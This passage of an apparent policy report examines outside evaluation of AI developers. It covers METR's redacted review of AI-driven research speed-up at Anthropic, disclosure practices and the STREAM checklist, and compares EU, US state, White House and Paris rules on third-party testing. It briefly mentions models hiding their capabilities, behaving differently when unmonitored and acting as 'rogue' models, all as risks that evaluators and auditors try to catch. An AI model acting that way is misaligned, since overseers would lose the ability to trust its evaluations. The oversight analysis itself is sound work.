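### Which conclusions can a reader check?

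METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says every redaction important to its conclusions is either listed in this table or described elsewhere in the report, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

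A reader can use such a table to take the conclusions one at a time and see what is left to support each.

Readers can partly check the size of the speed-up. The estimate from AECI alone is about 1.9, and METR's overall estimate, which also draws on the redacted evidence, is about 2, so readers seem to lose little from the redactions here. But they can't tell whether the redacted evidence is what persuaded METR not to take the lower estimates more seriously.

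The cause of the speed-up in AI research is much harder to check. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up have been redacted. She works at METR but wasn't part of the project and hasn't seen the unredacted report. The public evidence is thin and mixed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

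The public can hardly check the claim that there are no obstacles to further acceleration. Mowshowitz lists it among the report's central conclusions and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Outsiders can still build on conclusions they can't check, but any error carries over into their own work. Cotra uses METR's estimate to work out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She reasons that progress comes from more computing power and better methods, so if computing power is growing at its old rate, methods must be improving two or three times as fast for overall progress to double. Experiments also need computing power, so in her simple model AI must multiply researchers' labour by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. She then increases this estimate to about ten times, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

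The result of this calculation is very sensitive to the overall speed-up assumed. Suppose computing power and better methods normally contribute equally to progress, and AI is the only cause of the speed-up. An overall speed-up of 1.3 would then require methods to improve 1.6 times as fast and labour to be about 2.6 times as productive. A speed-up of 3 would require methods to improve 5 times as fast and labour to be 25 times as productive. METR considers both 1.3 and 3 plausible, so the public evidence is consistent with AI being either a useful assistant or something with a far larger effect.

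Most people will see only the headline figure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is a fair summary, but it is broader than METR's claim about well-specified tasks.

Full disclosure wouldn't settle every question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret it. Still, a second opinion is most useful when evidence is ambiguous, and outsiders can't give one without seeing the evidence.

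### The public and private versions of the August report

METR also reviewed the estimate of the speed-up from AI in Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up significant but less than double. METR read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

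The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason for the speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

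The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it whether that estimate was 1.4 or 1.97. In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it.

A rapid speed-up may alarm regulators and please investors, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic would have wanted a higher or lower number. The conclusion would be easier to believe if it were plainly against Anthropic's interests.

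### Kinds of redaction, and how to disclose them

Information can go missing from a public report in several ways, and an evaluator can say something useful about each.

| What is missing | Example | What the evaluator can still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the evaluator saw but can't publish | Estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic | What type of evidence it is, and which conclusions depend on it |
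| Passages cut from the developer's own report | Five passages in an Anthropic risk report that METR reviewed earlier in 2026 | Whether the full version supports the public one |
| Evidence the evaluator never got | How Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety | What the evaluator asked for, and what happened |
| Material the evaluator holds back itself | Test questions about biological weapons | How it wrote and checked the questions, with harmless examples |

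The third kind is the easiest to overlook because the report contains nothing to redact. METR and Anthropic had planned a check of Anthropic's computing power, but Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Readers know about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

A developer can also put the evidence in a separate document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), about Anthropic's February report, lists a non-public supplement with an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration, and questions from a staff survey. Readers of the public report might not have known about this material if METR hadn't listed it.

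METR now opens its reports with a short statement on redactions, so readers can compare the reports. In its March pilot with four companies, METR said it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reported no redactions. The November statement is by far the least reassuring of the three, and a reader who sees only METR's name on all three reports would miss that.

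These statements are useful because METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Without that right, readers couldn't tell a complete report from a heavily cut one. But METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so its statements may be milder than its actual view. In November it wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

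If readers have to rely on METR's judgement, any conflicts of interest on its team also matter. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### STREAM, a checklist for reports

A reader can also compare a report with a list of what it ought to contain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose such a list for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with advice from 23 experts and expect it to be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, including AI that improves itself. Several members of the team work for METR or SecureBio, whose own reports the list could be used to judge.

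The table applies STREAM's six parts to METR's AECI estimate. The fit is rough because METR analysed scores that Anthropic had produced instead of running its own test.

| STREAM asks about | What a good report contains | METR's AECI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | The danger, the results that would confirm or rule it out, and a sample question | Good on the danger; an index of many benchmarks has no typical question |
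| **Test construction and grading** | Number and type of questions, who or what graded them, and checks on the grading | Depends on Anthropic's account of each benchmark |
| **Elicitation** | Exact model version, safeguards in place, and methods used to get the best performance | Depends on Anthropic, since METR didn't run the unreleased models |
| **Performance** | Typical scores, uncertainty, and results under other conditions | Good: an interval and a range of alternative analyses |
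| **Baseline** | A human score or another point of comparison | Good: Anthropic's earlier pace and other developers' models |
| **Interpretation** | Overall conclusion, what would disprove it, forecasts, disagreements, and time allowed before release | Mixed: METR gives reasons it could be wrong and reports that the team wasn't unanimous, but publishes no forecasts |

METR's estimate does well against the STREAM reporting standard only on the parts that METR controlled, and its September summary of Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same limitation. The summary names the tests METR ran itself, such as Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and says that METR could read the model's reasoning. But to apply STREAM fully, a reader would also need to know how Anthropic ran and graded the 212 benchmarks whose scores it supplied.

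McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM assesses the quality of reporting, not of the test or of the judgement about risk, so a high score doesn't mean a conclusion is right. The checklist also doesn't measure how much of the evidence is missing. A company could publish one benchmark in full detail and withhold nine others that contradict it.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when details are too dangerous to publish, the developer share them with an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. In the November case, METR was already the independent third party, so someone else would have to read the unredacted report to tell the public whether METR's judgement was sound.

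### Who else should see the evidence?

Canada's AI safety institute suggests different levels of disclosure for different readers. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the institute's guidance for the International Network, distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the developer. The public should get at least:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the kind of use it is meant to represent
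- the method
- the model and its settings
- the uncertainty and limitations
- any conflicts of interest.

Trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it.

The guidance suggests withholding dangerous datasets and attack methods, as well as test questions that could end up in training data. When evaluators withhold a dataset, they should still describe how they built it and perhaps add made-up examples. Commercial secrets aren't on its list. Anthropic says it made its redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is partly a safety argument, because a faster race leaves less time for precautions, but Anthropic also benefits commercially while its rivals lack the information.

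A British parliamentary committee has asked Anthropic for a middle level of disclosure, in which the committee would see the unredacted report but keep it confidential. Its chair, Liam Byrne, first asked for the unredacted report on 27 November. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive, though she accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

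Byrne makes a good distinction, and the Canadian institute makes the same one. A confidential copy could still leak, and members of parliament aren't trained to judge estimates of algorithmic progress. They could appoint an expert to read it for them, which would give the public a second informed opinion.

### What are outside reports for?

People who want outside evaluation disagree about what it should produce. Apollo Research wants evaluators to test the safety claims that developers state. On this view, a redacted report can still be very useful, because a verdict is short and reveals few secrets. METR's companion review partly takes this approach. Anthropic claimed that the risk was low and that the speed-up was below a factor of 2. METR agreed with the first claim and cast doubt on what the second implied about the threshold. A reader who shares Apollo's view should look for the exact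 claim and the evaluator's verdict on it, and be wary if the claim is so vague that almost any evidence would confirm it.

Cotra thinks that most companies' claims are that vague, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants evaluators to act more like scientists, who form their own hypotheses and publish as much of the evidence as they can. She gives three reasons:

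- Companies could learn from one another's safety practices, which they can't easily discuss in private.
- Scientists outside the companies could join the debate, with less to gain from going fast.
- Everyone could judge whether the evaluators were any good.

Cotra's example is the Hugging Face break-in, which she helped investigate. The investigators didn't publish their prompts or code, but she thinks a careful reader's interpretation of that report is "about as good as mine". No one could say the same of the November assessment. A reader who follows her standard would give real weight to the AECI figures and treat the 80% as the opinion of well-informed people. Cotra herself seems to go further, since in November she accepted the conclusion about AI's role without having seen the reasons for it, and called the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She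 knows the team and may have good reason to trust its judgement, but most readers don't have that advantage.

Her first reason also shows why redaction is hard to avoid. Evidence detailed enough for a rival to copy a safety practice may also help the rival build a stronger model. Details useful for safety are easier to separate from details useful for building stronger models in a report on monitoring than in one on what speeds up research.

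Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make outside evaluators' results useful, now that leading companies have promised them access. The warning in the title applies well to redacted reports. METR had eleven weeks and fifteen interviews, which gave it a good chance to find the truth but don't prove that it did. When Anthropic announced METR's new access in October, it said that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". The public got the conclusions in November, but only a small part of the evidence.

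Apollo's approach suits questions with an agreed measure, such as whether a benchmark score is rising twice as fast as before. Cotra's is better for questions where nobody yet knows what would count as proof, such as why the score is rising. If the evidence for such a question has to stay secret, a second team could examine it and write down its own estimate before seeing METR's. If that team also put AI's share of the speed-up near 80%, readers would have a much better reason to believe the figure, and Anthropic wouldn't have to publish more confidential information.

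## Which laws and agreements call for outside evaluation?

As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws of California and New York flatly require a developer to let outsiders test its models. The EU comes closest, through an optional code and the European Commission's power to test models itself.

| Instrument | Status | Who chooses the evaluator | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
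| EU AI Act | Binding; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The Commission, for its own evaluations | No safety test results |
| EU Code of Practice | Optional way to show compliance with the Act | The developer | A summary of its risk assessment, where this helps to manage the risk |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The developer | Nothing about the audit |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | The developer, if it uses one | A safety framework, and how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model |
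| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | The developer, if it uses one | Much the same as in California |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | In practice, the developer | No set report |
| Licensed private evaluators | Proposed | The developer, from an approved list | Whatever the licence requires |

### The EU's law and its optional code

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and must reduce the risks they find. The Act mentions independent outside testing only as one way to evaluate the models.

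Independent experts drafted a code of practice for the European Commission that details the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the chapter on safety and security, which the Commission describes as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, although signing isn't conclusive proof. Companies can also comply in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

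Signatories to the Code must have independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. They get "adequate access", which can include a model's activations, its raw chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time. It also bars developers from storing or analysing an evaluator's test questions without permission, which would protect private tests better than the usual set-up.

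Under one of two exceptions, a developer doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the Code's process. Similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The exception makes sense for a minor update, since a month of testing on a nearly identical model has little benefit. But the developer usually runs the benchmarks, and two models with the same scores can still behave differently when they detect no monitoring.

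A developer is also excused if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. This would have been easy to argue in 2025. That August, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that few outside organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. The excuse is weaker now for subjects such as deception and biological weapons, where OpenAI and Anthropic have both found evaluators. It could still apply to a less studied risk, such as large-scale manipulation. A developer that relies on this excuse must search early and treat the lack of an outside check as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

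Signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access after release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers that draws mainly on the Code, therefore lists independent external assessors under post-release monitoring.

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles these models, sees much more than the public does. It gets each signatory's unredacted safety framework and a report on each model. The report includes any outside evaluations the company can share without breaching confidentiality. If there were no outside evaluations, the company must explain why.

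Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to act without the Code. It can demand information and access to a model. If the developer's documents aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It is the only body in the table that can choose an evaluator over a developer's objections. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

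### The White House Accord

The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments from companies. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order under which companies may voluntarily submit models for government review before release. The Next Web reports that the order asks for models 30 days ahead, while an earlier draft would have made testing mandatory, with a 90-day period.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop large models, did not. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

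1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

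The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same date.

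Awkwardly, the auditor is due a month before the standards it is supposed to audit against, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

The auditor's role is also unclear. The accord refers to an "auditor or evaluator" who assesses the company's controls. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers only to an auditor who will "monitor model safety". An accounting firm could check whether staff respond to alarms as the rules require, but probably couldn't tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. The four layers also don't specify who counts as independent or how much access the auditor gets. OpenAI has already presented its four embedded assessors as part of its answer to the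 accord, but another company could choose much lighter scrutiny.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation and mentions that laws might follow. Anthropic's chief executive said it was only "a start". The task force has sounded sterner since. In October it told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

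### California and New York

California's SB 53 places its strictest requirements on developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures meant to reduce them. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement.

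A company could comply by writing that no third parties were involved. Even that is a little better than silence, because journalists and customers can compare it with its rivals' answers. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that exaggerates its outside testing could be breaking it. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

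New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to bring it close to California's law. The agreed version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires companies to disclose whether and how they use outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire any. It is stricter about incidents, which companies must report within 72 hours, and it creates a state office to oversee the companies.

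The federal government wants fewer such laws. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order from December 2025 was meant to protect AI companies from the cost of complying with rules that vary by state. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so only Congress or the courts could remove these two against the states' wishes.

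### Licensed private evaluators

Some people want a system between self-regulation and government testing. In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these bodies but could choose which. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic.

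SB 813, a California bill from 2025, proposed voluntary certification for AI developers. The state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify developers, and certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their AI. The bill did not pass that year.

The risk of losing its licence gives an evaluator a reason to be strict, but it also has a reason to be lenient, because its customers can go elsewhere. How strict it is depends on how closely the government supervises it. A state office that can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one will revoke licences only after a disaster. Because certification brings legal protection, a careless certificate could also weaken an injured person's case. Assigning evaluators to companies, as some of the schemes described earlier do, would remove the incentive to shop around, but it would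 also largely eliminate the market.

### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

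Each company can decide for itself whether "where appropriate" means before every major release or almost never. The Code's exceptions are also broad, but a developer who uses one has to give the AI Office a reason. The Paris Call may do more through its alerts, if a company that learns of an attack on its model warns other companies whose models have the same weakness.

### What follows from a bad result?

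Suppose an outside evaluator finds, just before a model's release, that the model gives serious help with a biological weapon in one attempt out of twenty, despite its safeguards.

A developer that signed the EU Code would compare this with the limits in its own safety framework. If the risk is unacceptable, the Code requires the developer to add safeguards and assess the model again before putting it on the market. But the developer wrote those limits and might decide that one in twenty is acceptable. If the AI Office disagrees, the Commission can ask for changes, restrict the model or have it withdrawn, and can also fine the developer. The evaluator cannot stop the release, but its report may give the Commission a reason to step in.

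Under the White House Accord, the finding would go to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. The company may release the model in the meantime. If the committee does nothing, the public may never hear about it.

In California, whether the release is illegal depends on what the company has promised. If its published framework rules out releasing such a model, a release would break the law, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. If the company has promised only to "consider" outside findings, there may be no violation. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks. The fine is also small for a large company. One with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

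The Paris Call sets no common threshold for deciding that a model has failed. A bad test result before release may not count as an incident, because nobody has been harmed.

### Does evaluation without consequences change anything?

A sceptic could argue that testing is pointless if a company can read a damning report and release the model anyway, and American experience gives this argument some support. In 2023 seven companies made voluntary promises to President Biden's White House, some of which called for third-party oversight. O'Brien and Miller noted that the promises didn't specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. Three years later, the accord has dates and a board committee, but it still doesn't define a qualified auditor or include a penalty.

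Still, the voluntary tests described earlier led developers to fix some problems and exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. In these cases, the company was willing to listen. Voluntary evaluation helps a careful company that has made a mistake much more than it restrains a reckless one. A written warning may also matter later, because a company that received one can't easily tell a court that it didn't foresee the danger.

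Supporters of voluntary testing reply that rules need evidence, which has to be gathered first. In the earlier example, two evaluators measured attack success rates of 12% and 18% on the same model. Under a legal limit of 15%, the model would comply by the first measurement but not by the second. Until evaluators know how much their results vary, a numerical limit would mostly reward companies for choosing an evaluator whose results favor them. There is also some precedent for starting with voluntary work, since developers wrote safety frameworks voluntarily before the EU Code and SB 53 made them mandatory. METR's example framework draws on both of those texts and on the companies' policies.

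Asking for more evidence before legislating can be an excuse to delay indefinitely. Even without an agreed measure of risk, lawmakers can require that outside evaluators get access, that their results go to a regulator, or that the company respond to them.

Adding penalties to the present system could make the evidence less reliable. In Gujarat, the regulator could penalise plants that broke the pollution limit, and the auditors those plants chose tended to report readings just under it. Most of the instruments in the table also let developers choose their evaluators. If a bad result automatically blocked a release worth billions, developers would have a much stronger reason to pick a lenient evaluator or restrict a strict one's access. Developers should therefore lose the power to choose their evaluators before heavy penalties are introduced, or at least at the same time.

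A milder consequence could come sooner. A law could require developers to respond publicly to each serious finding within 30 days, stating what they changed or why they changed nothing. Where the details are dangerous, the regulator would receive a confidential version. This would not require an agreed limit on risk, and it would make a damning report much harder to ignore.
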